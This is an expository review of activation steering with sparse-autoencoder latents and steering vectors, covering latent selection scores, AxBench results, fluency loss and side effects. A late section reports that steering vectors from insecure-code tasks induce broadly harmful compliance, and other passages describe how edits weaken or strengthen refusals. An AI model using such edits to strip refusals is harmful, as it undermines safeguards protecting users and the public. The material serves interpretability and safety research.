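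A good detector also has to discount other concepts, which can make it a poor direction to add. In the earlier example, the reader for "cat" was (1, −0.75) and the reader for "happy" was (0, 1.25). Adding (1, −0.75) to an activation raises the "cat" reading by 1.56 but lowers the "happy" reading by 0.94. Adding the decoder direction, (1, 0), raises "cat" by 1 and leaves "happy" unchanged. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a similar point from a 2014 paper on brain imaging to explain why they treat the decoder's directions, not the encoder's, as the concepts. Using decoder directions avoids this side effect, but later layers may still not use the part of the activation that a decoder direction helps to rebuild.

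A direction that detects a concept can sometimes also produce it, but this has to be tested. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, compared steering with probes to contrastive activation addition on three tasks: handling knowledge conflicts, controlling sentiment and avoiding toxic text. On Gemma 2 2B, the probe barely helped with knowledge conflicts, raising the success rate from 41.1% to 42.4%, while contrastive activation addition raised it to 60.3%. On Llama 2 7B, the probe did slightly better than contrastive activation addition on all three tasks.

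### Input and output scores

Arad and colleagues measure how well a latent detects a concept separately from how well it produces one. They begin by treating the latent's decoder direction as if it were the model's last activation, applying the usual final normalisation and then multiplying by the unembedding matrix. This shortcut, known as the logit lens, gives every token in the vocabulary a score. They use the 20 highest-scoring tokens to represent what the latent should make the model write.

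The input score uses texts that strongly activate the latent. It is the share of the most strongly activating tokens that are also on the list of 20. A latent that activates on "hair" and has "hair" on its list would have a high input score.

For the output score, they give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the latent by ten times the highest value that any latent has on that prompt. They then find the listed token that the model ranks highest as its next word and compute

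P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the edit minus P without it. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so the first factor is close to 1 for any likely token and the score is mostly the probability p. On a neutral prompt P is usually near zero before the edit, so one run of the model is enough. It takes about six seconds per latent on one graphics card.

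Two latents in Gemma 2 show the difference. One, in layer 8, is active on the word "primary" and has "primary" at the top of its list, with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues raised its activation a lot, the model continued "She saw a" with "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The other, in layer 22, has "hair" at the top of its list, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, the model wrote about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

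The "primary" latent affects the output, but not in the way its label suggests. At medium strength, the model wrote about a teacher. Arad and colleagues count this as no steering effect, though someone who wanted text about schools might be satisfied. An edit with a low output score therefore doesn't promote the listed tokens, but it can still affect the output.

A few latents score high on both measures, but they often produce words associated with the concept rather than words that express it. Raising a latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses" over and over, and raising one for "mission" made it write "statement". To check that this pattern was general, Arad and colleagues measured how often the generated words occur next to the top listed token in ordinary text. These words appeared next to that token far more often for latents with high input scores than for those with only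 a high output score.

The most common kind of latent depends on the layer. In random samples of 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, latents in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. This makes sense because few layers remain to change a direction added late in the model before it reaches the unembedding.

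Latents in the middle layers scored low on both measures. Yet the Golden Gate Bridge latent came from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, and steering with it changed the model's output dramatically. The output score is based only on the next token after one short prompt, so it could easily be low for a latent that changes what a model writes about over several sentences.

Arad and colleagues then counted how many listed tokens appeared in 20-token continuations. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average from 0.5–0.6 per text to 1.1–1.4. Discarding the same number of latents at random made no difference. Part of the gain came from favouring late layers, where the average was already about 0.8 without the filter. The test is somewhat circular, because the output score and the count use the same list of tokens.

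### Repeating AxBench with a filter

AxBench is a more independent test, because a judge compares the text with a label instead of counting listed tokens. Arad and colleagues repeated it on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents whose output score passed a threshold. The last two rows are the original AxBench results:

| Latents or method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
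| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Latents in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| ReFT-r1 in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement by comparing its filtered scores with AxBench's, but its scores were already much higher than AxBench's before filtering. In the new set-up, the strictest filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31.

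Several changes could explain the higher starting point. Arad and colleagues drew new instructions and used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also averaged each of the three marks over a concept's test responses before taking the harmonic mean, while AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each response first. Suppose one response gets 2 for the concept, 0 for following the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Under AxBench's method, both responses score 0, so the average is 0. Averaging first gives marks of 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2, even though neither response both expressed the concept and followed the instruction.

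For this reason, the table's comparison with ReFT-r1 isn't reliable either. ReFT-r1's scores come from the original set-up and might also rise in the new one.

The filter also makes the task easier by dropping concepts. The other methods had to steer towards all 500 concepts at each layer, while the filtered latents had to steer only towards concepts whose latents passed. Arad and colleagues don't report how many passed, but in their random samples a threshold of 0.01 already removed about 60% of the latents. A fairer comparison would score every method on the remaining concepts. The output score is most helpful to someone who needs a particular concept when that concept has several candidate latents, because the filter can't supply another if the only one fails.

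### Interpretability and steering

If output scores matter so much, a latent that is easy to describe may steer no better than one that is hard to describe. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by comparing whole autoencoders rather than individual latents. They trained 90 autoencoders, with 30 each for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, using five designs and six levels of sparsity.

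A language model used a latent's label to predict which new texts would activate that latent, and the autoencoder's interpretability score was the share of correct predictions. To measure steering, Wang and colleagues picked 100 labelled latents from each autoencoder and ran a version of AxBench on them.

Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings would be 1 if the more interpretable autoencoder in every pair steered better, and −1 if it always steered worse. It was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), which means that the more interpretable autoencoder steered better in roughly 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, for the sparsest autoencoders, which had about 50 active latents per token. With 520 or more active latents, the estimates were slightly negative but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

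Some positive correlation would appear even if interpretable latents steered no better than others. The judge checks the output for the concept in a latent's label, so an autoencoder with worse labels will tend to score lower because its outputs don't match them. These figures also compare whole autoencoders, so an operator can't use them to choose a latent within one. The correlation of 0.06 that Jedryszek and Crook found between individual labels and steering success is more relevant to that choice.

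Wang and colleagues also propose a new way to choose latents, which measures how much a latent changes the model's confidence about the next token. They call the measure Δ Token Confidence. In the version that worked best, confidence is

C = −log p

where p is the probability of the most likely next token. They raise a latent and subtract the old value of C from the new one. If the edit raises the top token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5, for example, C falls from 1.39 to 0.69, a change of −0.69. They look for large changes in either direction. Unlike the output score, this measure needs no list of expected tokens, so it could pick out a latent that changes the output in a way nobody predicted.

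These are the average steering scores:

| Latents | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Both selection methods helped on all three models, which supports the claim that measuring a latent's effect works better than looking only at what activates it. It is less clear that the new measure is better than the output score. Its averages in the table are 41%, 37% and 13% above the output score's, all below the paper's headline figure of 52.52%. For one autoencoder design on Gemma 2 9B, the output score did far better, at 0.389 against 0.143. Wang and colleagues also tried several subsets of latents for each autoencoder and kept the one that steered best, which makes the new method's scores higher than a user could expect.

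After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Interpretability may help only by excluding latents that do nothing. But choosing the best subset after seeing the scores also adds noise, which alone would weaken the correlation.

### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen instead got good results by improving how they matched latents to texts. At layers 17 and 32 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, they clamped the latents that best detected Stack Exchange tags and scored the answers as in AxBench. For several of the 11 forums, latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still did better. They tuned the method only on layer 32, so the results at layer 17 are a fairer test, and steering with latents improved there too.

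Some of this improvement comes from easier labels. A tag such as "baseball" is simpler to write about than a typical automatic label, and the scores for prompting rose as well. But easier labels alone should not have reduced prompting's lead over the latents in the score for including the concept. That lead was clear with Neuronpedia's labels and mostly disappeared with the new ones. This is good evidence that the latents now matched their labels better, although the maximum score is 2, so prompting may have had less room to improve.

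Tuning the strength for each latent probably matters less than Jørgensen and Hansen suggest. They describe AxBench as using one strength for all latents, but AxBench chose a strength for each concept, using five responses at each setting. Jørgensen and Hansen split their 20 responses in several different ways, each time using 15 to choose the strength and the other five to test it, which makes the choice less noisy. But when they steered with 100 random latents and those latents' Neuronpedia labels, the scores were close to AxBench's, so the new procedure can't account for most of the gain.

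The method normally discards latents with low output scores, but surprisingly, steering was only modestly worse without this step. Latents that the method selected also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels. So a test of detection found latents that steer, which seems to contradict the evidence from AxBench.

The kind of detection being measured may explain this. How well a latent matches a tag depends on how much of the post it is active on. A latent active throughout posts about baseball probably tracks the topic, which helps the model predict many later words. The "primary" latent is active on a single word and mainly helps predict the next one. The output score may also have been less necessary at layer 32 because that layer is late, but this doesn't apply to layer 17. Neither explanation has been tested directly yet.

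Like filtering by output score, the method is limited to concepts that latents happen to represent well, because it keeps only the best matches. Someone looking for a specific concept may find no good match.

### Steering grids

People often check a latent's label by steering with the latent once, at a typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that this checks one cell of a larger grid. The grid has a column for each strength and three kinds of row: one latent, several latents together, and random directions that disturb the activation by the same amount.

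The texts that most strongly activated one latent in Gemma 2 2B contained disclaimers about being an AI and comparisons with humans. Without an edit, 97.2% of the model's answers to three introspective questions contained a disclaimer. Subtracting 200 times the latent's direction, about a quarter of the length of a typical activation at that layer, reduced this to 61.1%. The edit also made the model speak as "we", which nobody could have predicted from the latent's label. This happened in 5.6% of answers before the edit and in all of them after it, and the text remained as fluent and varied as before.

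A latent for disclaimers in Qwen3 1.7B behaved even less like its label. Adding 500 times its direction reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 87.5% to 34.4%, and adding 1,000 times reduced it to zero, whereas a label based on the texts that activate the latent would lead people to expect more disclaimers. The answers instead described the model as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Only 12 of the 96 answers at the lower strength were free of obvious repetition, so part of this effect may come from damage to the model's text generation.

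Such clean cases may be rare. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened the 50 Qwen latents most closely tied to introspective answers and found no other coherent switch, so the Gemma latent is the only clear case across the two models. In Qwen, any strength that changed the model's voice also tended to make it repeat itself.

The other rows of the grid show what latents do together. Three Qwen latents had labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Subtracting any one of them at a strength of 500 did not damage recipes or instructions for changing a tyre. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted all three, some answers kept their layout but filled it with meaningless codes, such as "Vc. 100+" in a recipe for tomato soup. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that disturbed the activations as much. It happened in none of 360 answers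 with five other sets of three latents, though those edits caused other kinds of damage. The three latents evidently help produce ordinary instructions, a role their labels don't describe.

### One latent, many effects

A latent can be essential to a task without making the model write any one particular thing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) set the same latent to zero in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all next tokens changed, a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. Zeroing always subtracts a multiple of the same decoder direction, but the later layers can turn that into a different change in the scores in each context.

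To test whether a latent affects the output consistently, researchers remove it in different contexts and average the cosine similarity between every pair of resulting changes. An average near 1 means the latent pushes the output in nearly the same direction each time. If removing it lowers only "apple" in one context and only "car" in another, the similarity between those two changes is 0. When the average is low, researchers test for more complicated patterns, such as two opposite effects or changes that vary along only a few directions.

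Hoang and colleagues expected some latents to represent fixed information, such as a country, and others to support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. They looked for the second kind in Gemma 2 2B with tasks that have no fixed answers. In one, the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to sets of words, and the model must label a new list. Nine latents in one autoencoder were active on almost every example of this task. Setting all nine to zero reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while zeroing nine other latents that were similarly active left it at 93.6% on average.

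These latents are causally important, but almost none of them had a consistent effect on the output. Hoang and colleagues selected 239 latents across four tasks and three autoencoders, counting a latent once for each task in which it appeared. Only three had effects that mostly pointed in one direction. A latent used for copying has to help the model write "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so turning it up doesn't produce any single word or topic.

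Latents involved in recalling which country a city is in had only slightly more consistent effects. Of the 10,632 that were active in enough contexts, 25 had a single consistent direction of effect, and the effects of about another 19% varied along a small number of directions. For example, removing a latent for France might make "Japan" more likely in one sentence and "Spanish" in another.

These figures probably make steering look less promising than it is. The tests couldn't identify a pattern for more than half of the 10,632 latents, but some of those latents may still have one. More importantly, setting a latent to zero is usually a small edit, while steering often adds several times the latent's normal value. An edit that large can override the context. When Arad and colleagues turned up the "hair" latent far enough, the model wrote only "hair".

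### Decoder directions and their neighbours

Plain addition uses only a latent's decoder direction, so two latents with the same direction would steer identically, even if one was active all the time and the other almost never. A score based on activations would rank them far apart, which suggests looking at the directions themselves.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether decoder directions could predict the steering strength needed. They chose refusal-related latents already checked for their effect on the output. For each latent, they tried eight strengths and found the smallest that raised the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Latents with many similar decoder directions tended to need less strength. The rank correlation was −0.546 for Gemma 2 9B and −0.288 for Gemma 2 2B, both at layer 20, and about −0.2 for Llama 3.1 8B.

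Khan and colleagues suggest that overlap explains this, since pushing along one direction also pushes along its neighbours, which helps when they also promote refusal. The same overlap could make the edit less precise, but the experiments didn't measure side effects. The correlation can rank latents, but it was almost useless for predicting the actual strength.

Their results suggest that late layers aren't always best for steering. In Gemma 2 9B, only 2 of 75 latents failed to reach the target at layer 20, but 46 of 100 failed at layer 36. One reason may be that refusing is a decision about the whole answer, which a late edit has few layers left to influence, whereas writing "hair" requires only a push towards one word. Activation vectors also tend to be longer in later layers, so an edit of the same strength changes them proportionally less.

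Liu and colleagues use neighbouring directions to build a steering vector from many latents. The usual approach ranks latents by how differently they behave on texts with and without the concept, then combines the top k. Liu and colleagues found that adding more latents improved steering at first, then stopped helping or made it worse. They also replaced half of the top 100 latents with random ones ranked between 50 and 150. In 32 attempts, some of these mixtures steered better than the original 100.

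They attribute this to autoencoders splitting a concept across several latents. Some of these latents score high and others low, even though their directions are similar. Their method selects latents in rank order and, with each one, adds the latents from a larger pool whose decoder directions are most similar to it. It scales each added neighbour's contribution by its cosine similarity to the closest latent already chosen, and stops at k latents in total.

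This improved all 24 combinations of task, model and ranking method on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, but the typical gain was only about 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain, from 80.8% to 85.3%, was for avoiding toxic text with Llama. On Gemma 3 12B, 11 of 12 combinations improved, again mostly by small amounts. Random latents from the pool didn't help in the same way, so similarity seems to matter.

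It's less clear that the neighbours are pieces of the same concept. For a latent about strong frustration or anger, the method sensibly added a latent for profanity (cosine 0.20). But for a latent about differing perspectives in relationships, it added one for technical errors in programming (cosine 0.44). Either the labels are wrong or similar directions can belong to unrelated concepts.

The baselines in these experiments may be more important than the new method. Before Liu and colleagues added any neighbours, combinations of latents already beat contrastive activation addition in 20 of 24 comparisons, even though the latents had been chosen only by their activity on contrasting texts. A combination of many latents doesn't depend on any one of them being good at producing the concept. It also resembles a difference in means with the less relevant parts removed, so it is an easier test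 than steering with a single latent.

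## Lost fluency and side effects

An operator can get a larger effect by making the edit stronger, whether its direction is a difference in means or a decoder direction. Past some strength, the text becomes repetitive or no longer addresses the request. Even below that strength, the edit may change behaviour the operator didn't mean to change.

### What a strong edit does to an activation

Suppose an activation h has length 10, and v is a unit steering vector perpendicular to it. Adding a·v to h gives an activation of length √(100 + a²) and turns it by an angle whose tangent is a/10. Suppose a second token's activation also has length 10 and is perpendicular to both h and v. The last column of the table gives the cosine between the two tokens' activations after a·v is added to both.

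| Strength a | Length | Angle from h | Share of h left after rescaling to 10 | Cosine between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0° | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 11° | 98% | 0.04 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 27° | 89% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 45° | 71% | 0.50 |
| 20 | 22.4 | 63° | 45% | 0.80 |
| 50 | 51.0 | 79° | 20% | 0.96 |

Llama, Qwen and Gemma models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer processes it. At a strength of 20, the next layer therefore gets less than half of the original h, and the model can easily stop following the request. The activations of the two tokens also become more alike, because the same vector now makes up most of both. At a strength of 50, they are nearly identical. A model whose activations are nearly the same at every position will tend to write the same word at every position, which is probably one reason why strong edits produce text like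 "E E E E E".

Training also never prepared the later layers for such activations, so they may not respond sensibly. In practice, models tolerate fairly large edits. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Accuracy held up until the added vector was about 0.75 times as long as a typical activation in Llama 3.1, and about half as long in Qwen2.5 and Falcon3. These lengths correspond to turning h by 27 to 37 degrees in the table. Louapre's best Eiffel Tower edit was in the same range. However, answering a multiple-choice question takes only one token, so MMLU can miss damage that builds up over a longer text.

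An edit strong enough to produce the intended concept sometimes also damages the text. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) used latents to steer a model towards seven kinds of question. Stronger edits made the output match the intended kind better in all seven cases, but only five had a clear range where the match improved and fluency stayed high. The best match scores were above 0.9 for four kinds and about 0.6 to 0.7 for the other three. AxBench's strength curves show the same trade-off. Automating the edit doesn't remove it. *Mind the Coherence Gap* compared Goodfire's Auto Steer with prompting and found that the edited model had trouble staying coherent.

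### Preserving length

If the trouble comes from unusual activations, one remedy is to turn the activation towards v and then restore its original length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this on seven models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used difference-in-means vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, and separated the change in angle from the change in length:

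h' = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²)·u)

Here r is the activation's original length, s is the steering direction, and u is the direction of the rest of the activation. The operator chooses γ, the cosine between the new activation and s, and β, which scales the length. With r = 10, γ = 0.7 and β = 1, the new activation contains 7 of s and 7.1 of u. With β = 1.2, it contains 8.4 of s and 8.6 of u.

Preserving the length exactly worked poorly for strong edits. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8, while the intended effect changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. This fits another result from the same paper, that linear probes could detect the concepts almost as well from activations scaled to length one, but barely better than chance from length alone.

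Restoring an activation's original length after adding a vector at a fixed strength made little difference. Length therefore mattered mainly when the edit rotated every token's activation to the same angle, regardless of how far each had to turn.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a fixed length leaves too little room for the rest of the activation. This is hard to reconcile with the rescaling before each layer, which gives the next layer the same input at either length. But a longer activation makes the outputs of later layers smaller by comparison, so the extra length may instead limit the damage those layers do when they respond badly to an unusual input.

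*Selective Steering* (2026) reports the opposite result for small models. A rotation that preserved the length of Qwen2.5-3B's activations eliminated refusals, as intended. A version that didn't preserve length left the refusal score at 0.981 and made the text less coherent. The two papers may not conflict, because the failed version may have changed lengths by much more than 20%.

### Several layers, fewer tokens, less of the vector

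An operator can also divide the edit between layers. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared two versions of a method that learns a direction and adjusts its strength to each activation. One version edits every layer of Gemma 2 2B, and the other edits only layer 20. GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 0 to 2:

| Version | Gain in concept score | Loss in relevance to the instruction | Loss in fluency |
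|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Layer 20 only | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

Editing every layer had a larger effect and did less damage, especially to fluency. Some of the advantage may come from training more parameters, since it learns an edit for each layer.

Fading the edit's strength, as Xie did to stop models repeating a word, preserves fluency by editing fewer tokens. But the edit can then influence little beyond the opening words, which is enough to start a chain of reasoning but probably not to maintain a tone.

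A fourth approach, from *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), removes the component of the steering vector most responsible for shifting attention from relevant tokens to less relevant ones. When steering shifts attention away from the request, the model tends not to follow it. The component accounts for only a small fraction of the vector's length, and the edit keeps over 95% of its effect without it. Much of the damage to attention therefore seems to come from a part of the vector that contributes little to the concept.

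### Why one edit changes several behaviours

An edit can leave an answer fluent but still change it in unintended ways. Superposition is one reason to expect this. Suppose a later neuron responds to medical topics by measuring the activation's component along a direction whose cosine with the steering vector is 0.1, and it becomes active only when that component exceeds 0.5. Adding the steering vector at 3 times unit length raises the component by 0.3, which is not enough on its own to activate the neuron. Adding it at 8 times unit length raises the component by 0.8, which can activate the neuron at every token, whatever the text is about. A slight increase in strength can therefore turn absent side effects into widespread ones.

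This applies to both a difference in means and a decoder direction, because the neuron receives only the sum. A difference in means can also contain unwanted parts, as Claude's "be concise" vector did. A decoder direction avoids the biases of a set of contrasting examples, but the autoencoder may have combined several concepts in one latent.

Rotating an activation instead of adding a vector to it doesn't prevent side effects. *Angular Steering* (2025) confines the change to a plane and argues that this minimises interference, because other concepts lie in nearly perpendicular directions. But adding a vector confines the change even more, to a single line, and small overlaps with those directions still matter when the edit is large.

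An autoencoder with fewer redundant latents may not help either. Jedryszek and Crook raised the success rate of steering from 6.3% to 13.0% by penalizing large weights, but they didn't measure side effects. They suggest that the penalty removed redundant latents that would otherwise have interfered. But they steered by adding one decoder direction to the residual stream, so the autoencoder's other latents had no effect on the language model, and removing them couldn't have reduced interference there. A simpler explanation is that the remaining latents had better directions.

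### Two studies from 2024

AxBench checks only fluency and whether the answer follows the instruction, so it would miss most side effects. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point and adds that a study can report a large effect from one latent without measuring how selective the effect was. Two studies from 2024 looked for wider effects, both with latents.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (Durmus et al., 2024) tested 29 latents in Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views at strengths from −20 to 20, measuring accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions. Accuracy changed relatively little between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range, which was much the same for all 29 latents. The Golden Gate Bridge demo used ten times the latent's maximum, so if both experiments measured strength in the same way, the demo was well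 outside this range.

Within the range, the latents affected the behaviour their labels described, but also others:

| Latent | Related effect | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score up 10% | Age bias score up 13% |
| Opposition to abortion | Anti-abortion answers up 50% | Anti-immigration answers up 21.6% |

These changes are measured between steering strengths of −5 and 5. A latent about immigration changed the anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%. In the first row, a latent for awareness of gender bias unexpectedly made the model score as more biased.

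The result on immigration may come mainly from a correlation in ordinary text, where opinions on abortion and immigration tend to go together, rather than from overlapping directions. A model that has learned this correlation may shift its output on one topic when it is pushed toward an opinion on the other. Prompting should then have similar side effects, and in Anthropic's preliminary tests on these two topics, prompts were about as selective as latents. If this explanation is right, a cleaner direction wouldn't help much.

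Some side effects were good. Raising a latent for multiple perspectives to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, without reducing accuracy on the bias questions. The researchers warned that their accuracy estimates were noisy because they came from ten sampled answers per question.

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien and colleagues tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, refuse more harmful requests. They recorded which latents were active while the model refused one such request, tested the candidates on 250 other prompts and chose the latent that increased refusals most consistently. These were the results:

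| Edit | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt about safety | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Latent clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Latent clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The extra refusals of harmless requests are unsurprising, but the loss on school maths is harder to explain. The edited model got more benchmark questions wrong without refusing any, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 halved the GSM8K score, a sudden drop that thresholds in later layers could produce.

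Accuracy also fell, sometimes even further, when O'Brien and colleagues clamped a latent for Western philosophy instead of the one for refusal, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Strengthening refusal in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 78.9% to 60.7%. One formula in the paper leaves out the reconstruction error, but according to the description of the experiments, the edit adds it back, so a missing error term probably didn't cause the losses. The autoencoder for Phi-3 Mini was small, with 24,576 latents, and a larger one might have had a latent more specific to refusal.

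### Editing only when needed

O'Brien and colleagues suggested strengthening refusal only for suspicious prompts. Other methods adjust the edit for each token. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) sets the target cosine between a token's activation and the steering direction in proportion to their current cosine. A token with a cosine of 0.4 gets a target eight times as high as one with 0.05, so the edit has little effect on unrelated tokens. However, such a rule is poorly suited to introducing a topic that isn't already in the text.

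In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (October 2026) tested conditional edits in detail. They ran eight open models on 15,314 prompts from existing safety tests and collected 400 cases, 50 per model, in which the model had given a usable answer to a harmful request. A language model then wrote 29 variations of each request. Nineteen were still harmful, such as paraphrases and translations. Five kept the structure of the request but had a harmless aim, and five used its harmful words in a harmless question. A precise repair would make the model refuse the original and the 19 harmful variations but still answer the other ten.

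They tested four ways to apply a steering vector for refusal. AST adds the vector to every prompt. CAST adds it only when the prompt's activations match a chosen pattern. AdaSteer varies the strength with how harmful the prompt appears, and AlphaSteer learns a strength under a constraint meant to protect ordinary answers. These are averages over four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters:

| Edit | Harmful requests refused | Harmless variations answered | Change in MMLU accuracy |
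|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 98.4% | – |
| AST | 90.3% | 51.6% | −16.5 points |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | −6.0 points |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | −7.0 points |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.4% | −1.3 points |

CAST, which makes the edit conditional, lost 1.3 points on MMLU where AST lost 16.5, although it also refused fewer harmful requests. CAST was less precise on the harmless variations than its MMLU result suggests. With Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU accuracy fell by 0.07 points, but the share of harmless variations that the model answered fell from 97.1% to 70.8%.

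A likely reason is that MMLU questions look nothing like harmful requests and seldom trigger the edit, whereas the variations were written to resemble harmful requests. A general benchmark is therefore a weak test of any conditional edit. One method can score better than another because its condition is rarely met, even if that condition is wrong in most cases near its boundary.

The methods also mistook harmless requests for harmful ones in different ways. On Llama, AlphaSteer handled harmless questions containing harmful words well, but it often refused harmless requests structured like the original harmful ones. AST's performance dropped sharply on both kinds of request in several models. An automatic classifier scored the refusals, and it agreed with the majority of three human judges on 92.6% of a sample.

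### Side effects across methods and languages

Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, including differences in means, sparse-autoencoder latents, finetuning and prompting. They combined eleven measures of damage, covering fluency, general ability, bias and safety, and plotted the result against the concept score at each strength. Stronger effects generally came with more damage. Some edits made the concept stronger in the output than prompting did, but all of these also did more damage overall. Trained edits usually had a better trade-off than differences in means and other directions found without training on the output.

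Weak edits sometimes improved a measure unrelated to the concept. When Yang and colleagues reversed the direction, the improvement disappeared or became a loss. The effects of a general disturbance of the activations would be unlikely to depend on the direction's sign, so this is good evidence that at least some side effects come from the particular direction.

The damage also depends on the prompt's language. Yang and colleagues chose one strength per method on English prompts and reused it for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The difference in means raised the concept score by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages. But the loss in relevance to the instruction grew from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the others, and the loss in fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. Prompting caused much smaller losses in every language. Someone who tunes an edit on one kind of input and checks only that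 the concept still appears on another could miss most of the damage.

### Broad harm from a narrow vector

Finetuning a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that a steering vector derived from such a task can have a similar effect without changing the model's weights.

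They tested six open models on two sets of harmful requests and counted answers that were both harmful and coherent. In Qwen2.5-32B, the vector raised the share of these answers from 1.6% to 57.5% on one set and from 4.3% to 62.0% on the other. In all six models, the vector raised the share more than finetuning on insecure code did. Vectors derived from secure code didn't have a comparable effect, so the harm came from what the vector represented and not from steering itself.

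The tests don't cover everything that people mean by emergent misalignment. They measured compliance with direct harmful requests, which is closer to a loss of refusal. The original research stressed that a finetuned model may still refuse such requests while giving disturbing answers to open-ended questions. Dunefsky and Cohan had found more direct evidence in 2025, that a vector for writing vulnerable code could also produce harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions.

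A safety test that covers only the strongest edit can miss harmful answers that weaker edits produce. As the researchers strengthened the edit on Qwen3.5-27B, the share of coherent harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 37.4% and then fell to zero. By then the average coherence score had fallen from 94 to 4, and only 4 of 313 answers were coherent enough to count.

Korznikov and colleagues also found that edits meant to be harmless can weaken a model's refusals.

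### Are latents more selective at equal effect?

To test whether latents are more selective than steering vectors, a study has to compare their side effects at the same level of intended effect, or their intended effects at the same level of damage. Otherwise, an edit that does nothing would look selective because it has no side effects.

This excludes some results that seem relevant. *CorrSteer* (2025) reports a lower "side effect ratio" for latents than for contrastive activation addition. The ratio is the share of changed answers that went from right to wrong, so it does not show how large the benefit was. In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), a direction built from 64 latents was no better than a contrastive vector at stopping Llama 3.1 8B from adopting its peers' wrong answers while letting it accept their correct ones. The two directions had the same length, but directions of equal length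 can differ greatly in effect.

Yang and colleagues' curves are better suited to the question because they plot damage against the concept score. On Gemma 2 2B, however, single latents improved the combined score for concept, relevance and fluency by less than 0.1, so the researchers left them out of the comparison between languages. A difference in means reached higher concept scores, but these results don't show whether it did more damage than the latents did at the low scores they could reach.

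Conmy and Nanda's experiments on GPT-2 XL allow a comparison at equal damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text. A single decoder direction did better for anger, but for weddings the original steering vector did better at medium strengths than those rebuilt from latents. These results cover only two concepts on one old model, with steering vectors from a single pair of prompts, so they can't show which method is better in general. Surkov and colleagues compared image edits that changed the picture by the same overall amount, but they didn't include a fixed steering vector.

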